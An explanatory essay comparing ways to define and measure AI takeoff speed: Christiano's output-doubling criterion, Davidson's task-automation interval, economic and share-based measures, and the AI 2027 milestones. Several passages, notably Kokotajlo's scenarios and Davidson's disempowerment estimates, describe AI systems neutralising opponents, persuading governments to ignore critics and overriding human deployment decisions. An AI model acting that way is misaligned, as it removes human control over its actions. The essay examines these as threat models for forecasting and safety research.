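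Waiting for the weakest task to reach human level can make the interval too short. By 2034 the system in the table scores 300 in mathematics, 200 in software and 140 in office work. The more uneven a system is, the closer it will be to superintelligence when its weakest task reaches human level, and the interval could shrink to almost nothing. A transformation that people had lived through for a decade would then count as a fast takeoff. Davidson mostly measures an earlier interval, because he thinks the bigger disagreement is about how quickly AI gets to human level.

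Forecasters may also mean different things by AGI. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, suspects that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to have a mild version in mind, which lengthens the takeoff they report. Suppose a forecaster expects AI that can hold down many office jobs in 2027, AI that can replace any professional in 2031, and radical superintelligence in 2033. The forecaster has short timelines and a six-year takeoff if the 2027 system counts as AGI, but longer timelines and a two-year takeoff if only the 2031 system does. Cotra says the milder definition exaggerates the length of the takeoff, which assumes that the stricter one is correct. Whichever is correct, anyone comparing two forecasts has to check how each defines AGI.

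### Where the clock stops

"Superintelligence" covers an equally wide range. An AI that is better than the best human at every cognitive task may still be much less capable than millions of scientists, engineers and managers working together. Davidson expects less than a year between AGI and superintelligence, mainly because AGI would multiply the effort going into AI software more than tenfold. His end point is AI that very significantly surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Bostrom's end point is much more capable than that, so Davidson's figure is not an estimate of Bostrom's interval.

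How much the choice of end point matters depends on how capability grows. If capability doubles every 18 months, a system takes five years to become ten times as capable, 15 years to become a thousand times as capable and 30 years to become a million times as capable. Two people who use different end points could easily disagree by a decade about how long takeoff lasts. The choice hardly matters in an explosive takeoff such as Bostrom's accelerating case, where the system goes from a thousand to a million times its capability at the crossover in less than a day.

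Bostrom says a project can increase collective intelligence by running more instances of its software. If several billion human-level copies working together count as one system, that system could roughly equal humanity's combined intellect, even if no copy were smarter than an ordinary adult. But it is much less clear that the project would have AI+ under Chalmers's definitions, because copying does not obviously make any individual AI more intelligent.

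There is also no obvious test for whether an AI is vastly beyond all humans combined. Cotra argues that it is hard to say how "super" an intelligence is without specifying what it should be able to do in the real world. She prefers to ask how many years of technological progress, at the old human pace, would happen in each calendar year after AI automates scientists' intellectual work.

### Other clocks

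Cotra measures time by how much technology advances. Her example is the question of whether to slow AI down. Doing so might give people a year or two to absorb technology from 2100 before they have to deal with technology from 2200, so a century of technological change would take a year or two. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly warn that society may have no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error.

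Tobias Baumann's economic time works in much the same way. At 3% annual growth, world output doubles in a little over 23 years. If it doubled every year during a two-year takeoff, the takeoff would last about 47 years in economic time, because output would grow as much as it normally does over that period. If laws and governments changed no faster than before, the takeoff would last only two years in Baumann's political time. Using economic time alone would make this takeoff look comfortably slow and hide the danger that the economy would be changing many times faster than the institutions that regulate it.

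The interval can also be measured by how much alignment work fits into it, in which case a one-year takeoff can count as longer than a three-year one. Suppose that getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend would take 2,000 researcher-years. A field of 500 people would finish only three-quarters of that work in a three-year takeoff. If AI made each of them ten times as productive during a one-year takeoff, they would finish all of it in about five months.

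Nobody knows how much work is needed, and the true figure might be ten times higher than estimated. AI assistance would also help most towards the end of the takeoff, when the assistants are most capable and mistakes about whether to trust them would do the most harm. A calendar interval is much easier to state than an amount of useful work, which a forecaster can estimate separately.

### Capability without adoption

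Bostrom's interval does not depend on whether anyone uses the AI. Suppose a company as secretive as Hanson's UberTool takes a system from human level to strong superintelligence in eight months. Even if world output kept growing at its usual 3%, this would be a complete takeoff of moderate speed under Bostrom's definition. Davidson makes the same point about economic measures in general, noting that capabilities could grow explosively while bottlenecks delayed any effect on GDP. Bostrom treats the fraction of the world economy that takes part in the takeoff as a related but distinct question.

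Economic output might also rise very quickly without a takeoff in Bostrom's sense. If AI stopped improving at about human level, businesses could still spend decades finding uses for it, raising output as they installed it.

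## Doubling times of world output

Christiano's definition of slow takeoff depends only on world output, which economists already estimate every year, and not on how intelligent AI systems are. A takeoff is slow if a complete four-year doubling of output comes before the first one-year doubling, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

### What the criterion requires

A quantity that doubles in *n* years grows by an average of 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year. An eight-year doubling requires annual growth of 9.1%, a four-year doubling 18.9%, a two-year doubling 41.4% and a one-year doubling 100%. World output currently grows by about 3% a year. According to Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, its five-year average growth rate last exceeded 5% in 1974, so even a slow takeoff involves far faster growth than the world has seen in modern times.

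The growth does not have to be steady. Suppose output grows by 5% in one year, then by 10%, 20% and 45%, and then by 100%. Output slightly more than doubles over the first four years, so the takeoff counts as slow, even though annual growth rises from 5% to 100% within five years. Many people who hear "slow takeoff" probably imagine something much longer.

Christiano chose output because he expected very powerful AI to raise it sharply and thought it was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. Davidson adds that world growth would probably stay steady or slow down without AI, so if it accelerated and nobody could find another cause, AI would almost certainly be responsible.

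The criterion also reflects Christiano's main argument for expecting a slow takeoff. A worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, and he thinks a somewhat worse version of transformative AI would have almost as large an effect. He therefore expects AI that could raise growth to 50% a year to arrive before AI that could raise it to 100%, with a gap of probably years rather than months or decades. He regards nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception. If he is right, the most powerful systems will appear in a world that weaker ones have already changed a great deal, and safety plans that assume a world like today's will be out of date.

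Some futures fit neither category. If AI raised growth to 30% a year and held it there for decades, output would double every 2.6 years and the world would be transformed, but output would never double within one year, so there would be no one-year doubling to compare with the four-year doubling. Christiano added that an eight-year doubling would precede a two-year one, and so on, which covers some slower accelerations. A forecaster who uses only the main version, with four-year and one-year doublings, needs a third category for worlds in which output never doubles in a year.

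A disaster could also make the criterion indicate a fast takeoff without any contribution from AI, for example if a war halved world output and reconstruction doubled it the following year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) avoids this problem because its definition of explosive growth requires output to exceed 130% of its maximum in any previous year. Christiano's criterion could similarly require each doubling to end at twice the previous record.

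### An economy in two parts

A simple model shows what the criterion implies about AI. Suppose AI and people do the same kinds of work, so that total output is the sum of what each produces. Human output stays constant at 1, while AI output, *a*, multiplies by *g* every year. A one-year doubling starts when

1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*)

which gives *a* = 1/(*g* − 2).

If human output stays fixed at 1 and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output also reaches 1. The total then goes from 2 to 4 in a year. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01, so total output almost exactly doubled over those four years. This takeoff is therefore on the boundary between slow and fast.

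If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI produces an eighth as much as people do. Total output rises from 1.125 to 2.25 times human output in that year, after growing by just 12.5% in the previous four years. No four-year doubling comes first, so the takeoff is fast.

The table gives the results for several rates. A takeoff is slow if output grows by at least 100% over the four years before the first one-year doubling. In the last column, human output grows by 3% a year, which moves the boundary from a factor of about 3 to about 3.2.

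| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output relative to human output when the first one-year doubling starts | Growth in total output over the previous four years | The same, if human output grows by 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 185% | 213% |
| 3 | 1 | 98% | 119% |
| 4 | 1/2 | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 1/8 | 12.5% | 26% |

AI output follows an unbroken exponential trend in every row. A high enough growth rate can therefore produce a fast takeoff by this criterion without any jump in AI progress.

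*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this objection without the algebra. Its author found it hard to draw a plausible curve in which output doubled in four years before it doubled in one.

Christiano replied that this was the wrong curve to imagine. If AI output triples every year, it grows from almost nothing to equal human output in the four years before the first one-year doubling. That nearly doubles total output, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. He agreed that the result depends on whether AI output grows faster or slower than threefold a year, and thought it was growing faster at the time.

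He had put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30% when he proposed the criterion, and he now put it at 40–50%. Nearly all of that probability was on worlds close to the boundary, and he put the chance of a really abrupt change below 10%. The criterion gives opposite labels to a world in which AI output multiplies by 3.1 a year and one in which it multiplies by 3.3, even though the two would be very hard to tell apart while they were happening.

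The model leaves out some effects that would speed up growth and others that would slow it down. People and AI often produce more together than separately, so AI should begin to raise output earlier than the model implies. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that this effect would be enough to make takeoff clearly slow, because early systems could handle only short tasks and would need people for the rest. One of his readers thought the effect was small enough to ignore, but said they would expect a slow takeoff if they changed their mind about it. But AI companies also need to build computers and run experiments, which don't speed up in proportion to the number of AI workers, and they can't keep increasing investment at the recent rate forever.

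On the other hand, AI systems might work mostly on AI research, which only a small minority of people do. Research could then speed up once the AI workforce was equivalent to millions of people, long before it reached the equivalent of billions. How much this would add to measured output depends on the value assigned to AI research. Christiano concluded that takeoff would probably be fast by some ways of measuring output and slow by others. This is a problem for the criterion, because its main attraction is that people can settle it with statistics.

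Another participant tried to simplify the model by having AI output double every year, since that seemed to match a GDP that doubles in a year. But total output never quite doubles within a year in this version, because the human part of the economy doesn't double. Annual growth approaches 100% without reaching it, so the takeoff belongs in the unclassified third category.

The choice of four years and one year also matters. In the model with constant human output, a four-year doubling precedes a one-year doubling if AI output multiplies by less than about 3 a year. An eight-year doubling precedes a two-year doubling only if AI output multiplies by less than about 1.7 a year. If it multiplies by 2.5, the takeoff is slow by the first test but fast by the second, because the first two-year doubling starts after eight years in which world output has grown by only 24%. Christiano presented the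 two as versions of the same prediction, but a forecaster could reasonably expect one and not the other.

### Historical precedents

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) searches history for anything resembling a fast takeoff by this criterion. For each doubling of world output, the researchers checked whether output had already doubled over a period at most four times as long. They found two cases in which it apparently had not. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, apparently without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. The older case roughly coincides with the beginning of agriculture.

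The evidence for the older case is thin. In the sparse data from before 10,000 BC, output took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion. A doubling required growth of $1.8 billion, which would have taken about 45,000 years at that rate. AI Impacts considered an unrecorded faster doubling unlikely, but the output figures are estimates made long afterward, and a modest revision could change the result.

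A more recent period nearly qualified as a fast takeoff. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. But it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then fallen, so part of the growth after 1300 was a recovery. The Industrial Revolution did not qualify at all, so going by this precedent, a fast AI takeoff would resemble the arrival of farming more than the Industrial Revolution.

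Davidson reads Christiano's criterion as a claim about the ratio between successive doubling times. He calls a takeoff slow if every doubling takes at least half as long as the one before, and fast if one doubling takes at most a quarter as long as the one before. By his calculation, the doubling time of world output fell from 539 years around 1500 to 223 around 1820, 83 around 1870 and 33 around 1913. Each time it fell by a factor of between 2.4 and 2.7. On this reading the Industrial Revolution is neither slow nor fast, but it is slow by AI Impacts' test.

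### Delays and prices

Output may respond late to a new technology, or even fall at first. Matthew Barnett cites the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who explain that steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required costly restructuring before they brought benefits. A factory that replaces its steam engine with electric motors has to buy new machines, rearrange the floor and retrain its workers. Output and employment can drop while this happens.

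A delay does not necessarily change the order of the doublings. If every AI system raised output exactly five years after its release, the four-year and one-year doublings would both come five years later, and a slow takeoff would still count as slow. But the delay would matter because dangerous systems could exist for five years before any effect on output appeared in the statistics.

The order can change if the delay varies. Davidson points out that businesses might adopt more advanced AI more quickly, perhaps because it needs less help to do a job. Suppose a system released in 2030 takes six years to spread through the economy and a much better one released in 2033 takes three. Both would raise output in 2036, and three years of gradual progress would look like a single economic surge. A comment on *Heretical Thoughts on AI* distinguishes a slow takeoff with economic consequences from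 one without them. Evidence that industries will adopt AI slowly counts against the first, but it does not show how gradually AI itself will improve.

Physical capital can also limit output. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP only about fourfold if technology and the stock of machines and buildings stayed the same, because thinking cannot replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house. Going from a hundred billion human-level AI systems to a trillion might therefore raise GDP by much less than a factor of two. However, Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that growth would rise dramatically if machines could carry out all production, including making more machines.

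World output is also difficult to use as a measure because it adds together different goods, and the total depends on how statisticians value them. One critic of Christiano's criterion imagined that AI makes half of a fixed basket of goods much cheaper and leaves the price of the other half almost unchanged. If the cheaper half falls to a tenth of its old price, the basket costs 55% of what it used to, and the same money buys 1.8 baskets. If it falls to a ten-thousandth, the basket still costs just over 50%, and the same money buys not quite two, even though technology has changed far more.

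The result is very different if people keep spending half their money on each kind of good. After the ten-thousandfold fall in price, they buy ten thousand times as much of the cheap half and the same amount of everything else. Output has then risen about 5,000-fold measured at the old prices, but has only about doubled measured at the new ones. A geometric average of the two, the kind used in American GDP statistics, gives a factor of about a hundred. Whether a year contained a doubling could easily depend on which of these measures was used. The problem is minor at ordinary growth rates, when prices change slowly, but the criterion depends on statistics from a period in which some prices might collapse.

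### Output and danger

Even a perfect measure of output might not indicate how dangerous AI has become. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that advances in AI cause both faster growth and the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. The two may require different capabilities and follow them after different delays. He thinks anyone who expects the two to coincide has to explain why.

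He gives several reasons why the danger might come first. To replace most workers, an AI has to be cheaper than they are, whereas a single AI that advised a political faction could be worth a million dollars a day. New products need factories and testing, and have to compete with established firms. Conquest can be quicker, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI also wouldn't need to conquer anyone if it could persuade a government to keep ignoring the people who were worried about it.

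Kokotajlo describes two scenarios in which he thinks Christiano's criterion gives the wrong answer. In the first, industry takes several years to deploy each new technology. Weaker AI systems earn huge profits, smaller failures give people warning, and many projects have comparable systems of different designs. By the time somebody builds an AI that could take control, everyone is alarmed. Kokotajlo calls this a slow takeoff for safety purposes. But the AI neutralises its opponents faster than businesses can install robots, and growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%, which makes the takeoff fast by Christiano's criterion.

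In the second scenario, a government and a leading technology company requisition the country's main computing centres and build a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is worse than people at handling objects, but better at science and at predicting human behaviour, and it soon neutralises its opponents. It is too expensive to transform the economy straight away, and shortages of computing power and legal restrictions delay the transformation further. World output therefore doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's criterion, even though people lose control near the start of it.

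The scenarios show that world output and danger from AI can diverge, but not that they usually would. Kokotajlo accepts that the two are probably correlated and calls his arguments inconclusive, but he offers a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. World output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not really pick up until around 1850. If AI resembles a much faster Industrial Revolution, as Christiano has suggested, something comparable to colonial conquest could happen before anyone notices a change in world growth.

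In the discussion under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a critic disputed the history, arguing that anyone watching the leading countries could have noticed the acceleration well before 1700. Britain's population grew about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. Even the lower rate was very fast by earlier standards. If the world's population had grown that quickly from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have multiplied about 4,000 times, while common estimates are closer to 50.

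Kokotajlo answered that his figures for world output were noisier, and that an observer would not have been confident of a change until 1700. The critic said that the modern equivalent would be American output doubling in 15 years and then in seven, with observers recognising a new era only at the end of the second doubling. Kokotajlo found that plausible and accepted that the Industrial Revolution supported his argument less than he had thought. He also agreed that output in the most advanced country would be a better measure than world output. The conquests suggest that a moderate advantage can be decisive, but they are weak evidence that there would be no warning in the growth figures.

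Kokotajlo later reported that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because he thought AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. A company could then deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before anyone built a substantially better one. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind. Christiano's argument seems strongest for work that customers already buy over the internet, such as programming or translation. It is weaker where construction or regulators cause the delay.

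Regulation is central to Yudkowsky's objection. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he said he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining time went on bureaucracy, so designing it in an hour would hardly help. He thought world GDP would stay on its trend until an AI was powerful enough to get around the institutions that kept it there.

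Yudkowsky also rejected the inference that a slightly worse AI would have a slightly smaller effect. There will always be an earlier system with most of the same technology, but that system may have had almost no economic effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but none of them was a working aeroplane that was 80% slower.

Christiano's criterion does not classify Yudkowsky's scenario very well. Yudkowsky was willing to call the takeoff fast if an AI that consumed the solar system in a few days counted as doubling world output. If it doesn't count, output never doubles in a year and the takeoff goes in the third category. Two people could therefore agree on every detail of the catastrophe but disagree about whether the takeoff was fast.

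Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, guessed that Yudkowsky would give a slow takeoff by this criterion much less than a 30% chance, because it requires many separate things to happen. Somebody has to develop AI that can double the economy, and that AI must not lead to superintelligence within the next four years. Businesses have to use it for a wide range of purposes, and regulators have to let them. World output also has to double in one year at some point.

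The list makes the criterion look more demanding than the phrase "slow takeoff" suggests, but its conditions are not independent. Businesses would have a strong reason to use an AI that could double the economy, and governments would have a strong reason to permit it, so multiplying the separate probabilities would give too low a figure. The last condition also applies to a fast takeoff, so someone who thinks a slow takeoff is very unlikely may also think a fast one is unlikely, if they doubt that output will ever double in a year.

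### Other economic measures

Some economic measures don't compare two doublings. Davidson, for example, counts the years between 5% annual growth in world output and 20%. He chose 5% because it is clearly above the recent rate, and 20% because people would probably be struggling to keep up by then. He excludes growth from recovery after a war or other disaster.

The end point could also be set higher, at the 30% a year above which Open Philanthropy defined growth as explosive, about ten times the recent rate. If the growth rate doubled every two years, going from 5% to 20% would take four years and going from 5% to 30% would take a little over five. The difference would be larger if the growth rate rose more slowly as it approached 30%. If it levelled off at 25%, the takeoff would be complete by Davidson's measure but would never reach the 30% end point.

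Davidson's interval is easier to understand than a ratio of doubling times, though its end points are more arbitrary. It also mostly covers an earlier part of the takeoff than Christiano's criterion does, since growth of 20% a year is already enough to double output in four years. Suppose growth rises by one percentage point a year from 5% to 20%, and output then doubles in the following year. Davidson's interval is 15 years, which most people would call slow. But in the four years before the one-year doubling, output grows by a factor of 1.97, just short of doubling, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's criterion.

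Conversely, growth could go from 5% to 20% within a year, stay at 20% for five years and then reach 100%. Davidson's interval would be one year, but the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's criterion. Both results are valid, because Davidson's interval measures how suddenly growth leaves its normal range, while Christiano's criterion concerns how suddenly it becomes extreme.

AI could have a large effect on some parts of the economy without reaching the starting point of either measure. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model three paths to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. An economy that would otherwise grow at 3% would still be well short of Davidson's start point.

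The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators that might move earlier or more clearly than output. They include productivity, interest rates, electricity generation and capital's share of income, which should approach 100% if machines replace workers everywhere. One monthly update reported no decisive evidence of takeoff. Seven indicators, including output growth, were neutral, while three gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence.

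The two indicators with strong results, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were only continuing a long upward trend. The researchers compare recent data with a trend held flat from 2010, and they deliberately count the persistence of an earlier rise as evidence. An indicator can therefore reach the highest category without any acceleration since modern AI arrived.

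Baumann's *A framework for thinking about AI timescales* suggests measuring how long autonomous AI systems take to go from, say, 10% of the world's economic activity to 90%. In the two-part economy, AI's share is 10% when it produces a ninth as much as people and 90% when it produces nine times as much, so its output has to multiply by 81. That takes four years if AI output triples annually, the growth rate at the boundary of Christiano's criterion, and a little under two years if it multiplies by ten annually.

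Baumann also proposes measuring acceleration by how much less time AI takes to go from 50% to 90% than from 10% to 50%. In the two-part economy the two periods are equal, because AI output multiplies by nine in each. A difference between them would therefore show that AI output was no longer growing at a constant rate, which total output would show less directly.

The share measure works whether or not output ever doubles in a year. If AI replaced workers without raising production, it could reach 90% of economic activity, and Baumann's takeoff would be complete with no growth in world output. But the share is harder to observe than output, because someone has to decide which systems are autonomous enough to count, since Baumann excludes ordinary automation and software, and how to divide the credit when people and AI produce something together.

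Falling prices are a problem here as well. If AI did nearly all the world's accounting at almost no cost, accounting would make up very little of the economy by value, and AI's measured share could stay low while it did most of the work. Laws or customs might also keep AI out of many jobs it could do. For that case, Baumann suggests asking what fraction of economic activity AI could take over if people deployed it.

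## Intervals between automation milestones

Davidson's main measure of takeoff speed is the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. This measure depends on what AI could do if people deployed it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead measures takeoff inside a leading AI company. Its interval starts when AI can do the company's programming and ends at superintelligence.

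### From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

For Davidson, a cognitive task is any part of a job that the human brain does or that somebody could in principle do remotely. This covers much more than office work. A plumber who looks at a leak and decides how to fix it is doing a cognitive task, although tightening the pipe is a physical one. The *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by the pay people earn while doing it:

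*weight of a task = total pay people earn while doing it / total pay*

If people earn 2% of all pay while answering customers' questions, AI that can answer those questions adds two percentage points to the total.

"Readily" means that organisations would profit from doing the engineering and rearranging their work around the AI, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. AI that could do a hospital's paperwork only after the hospital had spent five years rebuilding its records would not count.

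The one-year limit affects how long takeoff lasts. The tasks within a job depend on each other, and businesses have usually needed decades to reorganise work so that machines could do part of it. AI that can do a whole job needs less reorganisation. A ten-year limit would greatly lower the AI capability needed for the 20% milestone but would probably lower the capability needed for the 100% milestone by less, so takeoff would start earlier and last longer.

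AI may be able to perform a task before there are enough chips to automate it. Suppose people write a billion business emails a day. AI can perform the task once a single copy writes emails as well as people do, but it can automate the task only when there are enough chips to write more than a billion a day. In Davidson's forecasts, the gap between these two milestones is usually small, because he expects AGI to take so much computing power to train that the same chips could run an enormous number of copies. The gap would matter more if AGI took little computing power to train.

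Davidson calls the choice of 20% of tasks fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, might be enough to reach 5%, and AI might already have transformed the world by 50%. AI that could automate 20% of tasks could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output, since output was about $100 trillion and about half of it went to workers. Davidson thinks that by the time AI can automate all tasks, it could very likely disempower humanity permanently.

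Bostrom's interval begins at about human level, when Davidson's is almost over. The earlier period matters for safety because its AI systems may resemble later, dangerous ones without yet being able to cause a catastrophe. The *Takeoff speeds report* argues that alignment research on such systems is likely to be especially useful. People might also get their first clear evidence of danger during this period, and weaker AI could change the balance of power between countries before AGI exists.

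### The 2023 results

In 2023, Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with different assumptions about how hard AGI is to develop, how quickly investment grows and how much AI speeds up research. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and the middle 80% lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years. When he counted only tasks in AI research, including chip design, the median rose to 4.3 years.

The second interval is longer because AI research is probably easier to automate than the economy as a whole. AI reaches 20% of research tasks early, when it has hardly begun to speed up its own development. By the time it reaches 20% of all tasks, it might already do 40% of research tasks. In the forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates that this would make AI research about 1.8 times as fast. Progress near the end is so quick that AI can do all research tasks only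 slightly before it can do all the others.

For example, AI might reach 20% of research tasks in January 2030 and 20% of all tasks in January 2032. It might then reach 100% of research tasks in October 2034 and 100% of all tasks in January 2035. For the same AI, takeoff would last four years and nine months measured by research tasks, but three years measured by all tasks.

The results exclude simulations in which AI does not reach 100% by 2100, which made up at least a tenth of all simulations. A simulation in which AI reached 20% and then stalled for a century would therefore not affect the median.

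A much simpler calculation gives eight years between AI that can perform 20% of tasks and AGI. Davidson's best guess was that AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train, or four more orders of magnitude. He estimated that, without help from AI, the effective compute in the largest training run would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a little over threefold. Including AI's help with research reduced his best guess to about five years, and the median fell to about three when he varied the assumptions.

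The simple calculation also shows how much the length of a takeoff depends on its starting point. If the tasks between 20% and 100% are spread evenly, so that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 percentage points, a takeoff that started at 50% would last five years instead of eight. If the same pattern held below 20%, one that started at 5% would last nine and a half years. The real spread may be very uneven, because AI has advantages such as speed and memory that help far more with some tasks than others. AI that reached 20% mainly through those advantages might be much further from 100% than that figure suggests.

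Davidson did not take his simulations literally, because they left out sudden jumps in AI progress, which could make takeoff very short, and the ordinary delays of development and deployment, which could make it longer. His own median was still three years, but he gave a 10% chance to less than four months and a 10% chance to more than 20 years.

The figures are also more than three years old. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and newer data moves his model's AGI date from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. In his model, takeoff tends to be faster when AGI is easier to develop. When Davidson reduced the median computation needed to train AGI by a factor of 100,000, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

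### Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

The *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes capabilities takeoff, which is how quickly AI improves, from impact takeoff, which is how quickly its effect on the world grows. The interval from 20% to 100% measures capabilities takeoff because it doesn't depend on whether anyone uses the AI. Impact takeoff can differ between fields. For example, regulation might keep AI out of hospitals for years without slowing its use in software research.

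The word "readily" means that this measure, despite its name, does not depend only on AI capability. If businesses kept better digital records, they could install the same AI faster, so more tasks would meet the one-year condition even though the AI had not improved.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson roughly estimates that if AI systems do what people intend, they will go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in about three years, but businesses will take about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of tasks to using it for more than 95%. He expects adoption to take longer because workers and firms that stand to lose their place will try to block it, and because many people will hesitate to let AI make important decisions even if there is strong evidence that it is safe.

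AI companies might also prefer to use their best systems for their own research. If they released those systems only when further improvement became difficult, AI's impact could stay small for years and then rise suddenly. Davidson expects impact to follow capabilities closely within AI research, where regulation and public distrust matter less.

If AI systems do not do what people intend, he expects impact takeoff to be faster than capabilities takeoff, because people's decisions about deployment would limit AI's impact until the systems could override those decisions. He gives about a 15% chance that AI could disempower humanity before it adds $3 trillion a year to the economy. That much output corresponds to automating about 6% of cognitive tasks, so an impact takeoff measured from 20% automation would not have begun.

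### New tasks, expensive AI and the start point

Weighting tasks as of 2020 leaves out any work that people have invented since. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* suggests a comparison with 1700, when most people worked in agriculture. Machines may since have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did then, while remaining far from able to do the rest. Measured by the tasks of 1700, takeoff would have passed 20% long ago and still not be finished.

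Similarly, simple software might gradually take over 20% of the tasks of 2020 while people moved into new work, such as supervising AI agents. Davidson accepts that this could feel like ordinary progress if it took decades, even though his measure would count takeoff as having started. The end point is less vulnerable to this problem, because AI that could do every cognitive task from 2020 could do science, run companies and train for unfamiliar jobs, so it could probably do most newly invented work too.

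In principle, "readily" rules out AI that is too expensive to use profitably, but Davidson's forecasts assume that cost will rarely matter. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that renting a computer as powerful as a human brain would cost about $10 an hour, and that the price will keep falling. Davidson acknowledges that demand for chips could push the price back up, and that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive.

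Suppose a system can do a consultant's work in 2030 for $10,000 an hour, the consultant charges $200, and the system's price falls tenfold every year. The system is not worth using until 2032, when its price reaches $100 an hour. If the hardest tasks also need the most computation, delays like this will lengthen the takeoff by pushing back its end more than its start. They can also hide danger, as in Kokotajlo's scenario of an AGI that is powerful but too expensive to transform the economy.

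The 20% point would also be very hard to observe. The *Takeoff speeds report* says that its capability measures are mostly not straightforward to measure, and that they may be "made-up concepts derived from a growth model". Davidson made a rough check using estimates that put the AI market at $10 billion to $100 billion a year. Automating 1% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $500 billion a year, so he concluded that AI could not yet automate even 1%. But revenue can understate what AI could automate, because customers may not have bought everything they could use, and because AI may do some work very cheaply.

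Researchers could do better by drawing a random sample of tasks, weighted by pay, and trying to get AI to do each one. They would still have to judge whether businesses could make the necessary changes within a year and whether there were enough chips to replace everyone. If AI's share were rising by five percentage points a year, a ten-point error in estimating it would move the estimated start of the takeoff by two years, while the median takeoff lasts only three.

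Davidson also reports results at fixed times before full automation, which requires no start point. In his simulations, the median doubling time of world output was 8.4 years when AI was five years from being able to automate everything, 2.4 years when it was two years away, and 0.7 years when it was one year away. These growth rates are probably too high because the model has no delays in deployment.

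### The milestones in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes a fictional company called OpenBrain that automates its own AI research. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define four milestones for such a company.

A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do all the programming in AI research. An AI company must be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as the company has human researchers, using 5% of the company's computing power. Each copy must also finish programming tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. A company with 1,000 researchers could run 30,000 copies, which together would do as much programming as 900,000 people as fast as its best programmer. People would still decide which experiments to run.

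A superhuman AI researcher meets the same requirements for speed and number, but it matches the company's best researcher at the whole job, including choosing which experiments to run.

To count as a superintelligent AI researcher, an AI must be twice as far above the best human researcher as that person is above the company's median researcher, measured in doublings of the value of their work. If the best researcher's work is worth four times as much as the median researcher's (two doublings), the AI's work must be worth 16 times as much as the best researcher's (four doublings).

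The definition of artificial superintelligence applies the same comparison to every cognitive task, using the best and median professionals in each field rather than in one company.

| Milestone | Median forecast | 80% interval | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | August 2027 |
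| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | December 2027 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland derived the forecasts by estimating how long human researchers would need for each step and then allowing for AI's help. They assumed that the company would get no additional computing power for training, so the dates are for a takeoff driven by better software alone.

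The median takeoff lasts 13 months, but the 80% interval runs from three months to more than 70 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher or very close to one, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hardest for AI. In that case, takeoff would have almost the same length measured from either milestone.

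The table does not show when they expected takeoff to begin, because it takes the superhuman coder's arrival in March 2027 as given. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes several newspapers for treating 2027 as a confident prediction or comparing it with later medians. 2027 had been the most likely year, which can be much earlier than the median when the forecast has a long tail of later dates.

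### New definitions and the 2026 updates

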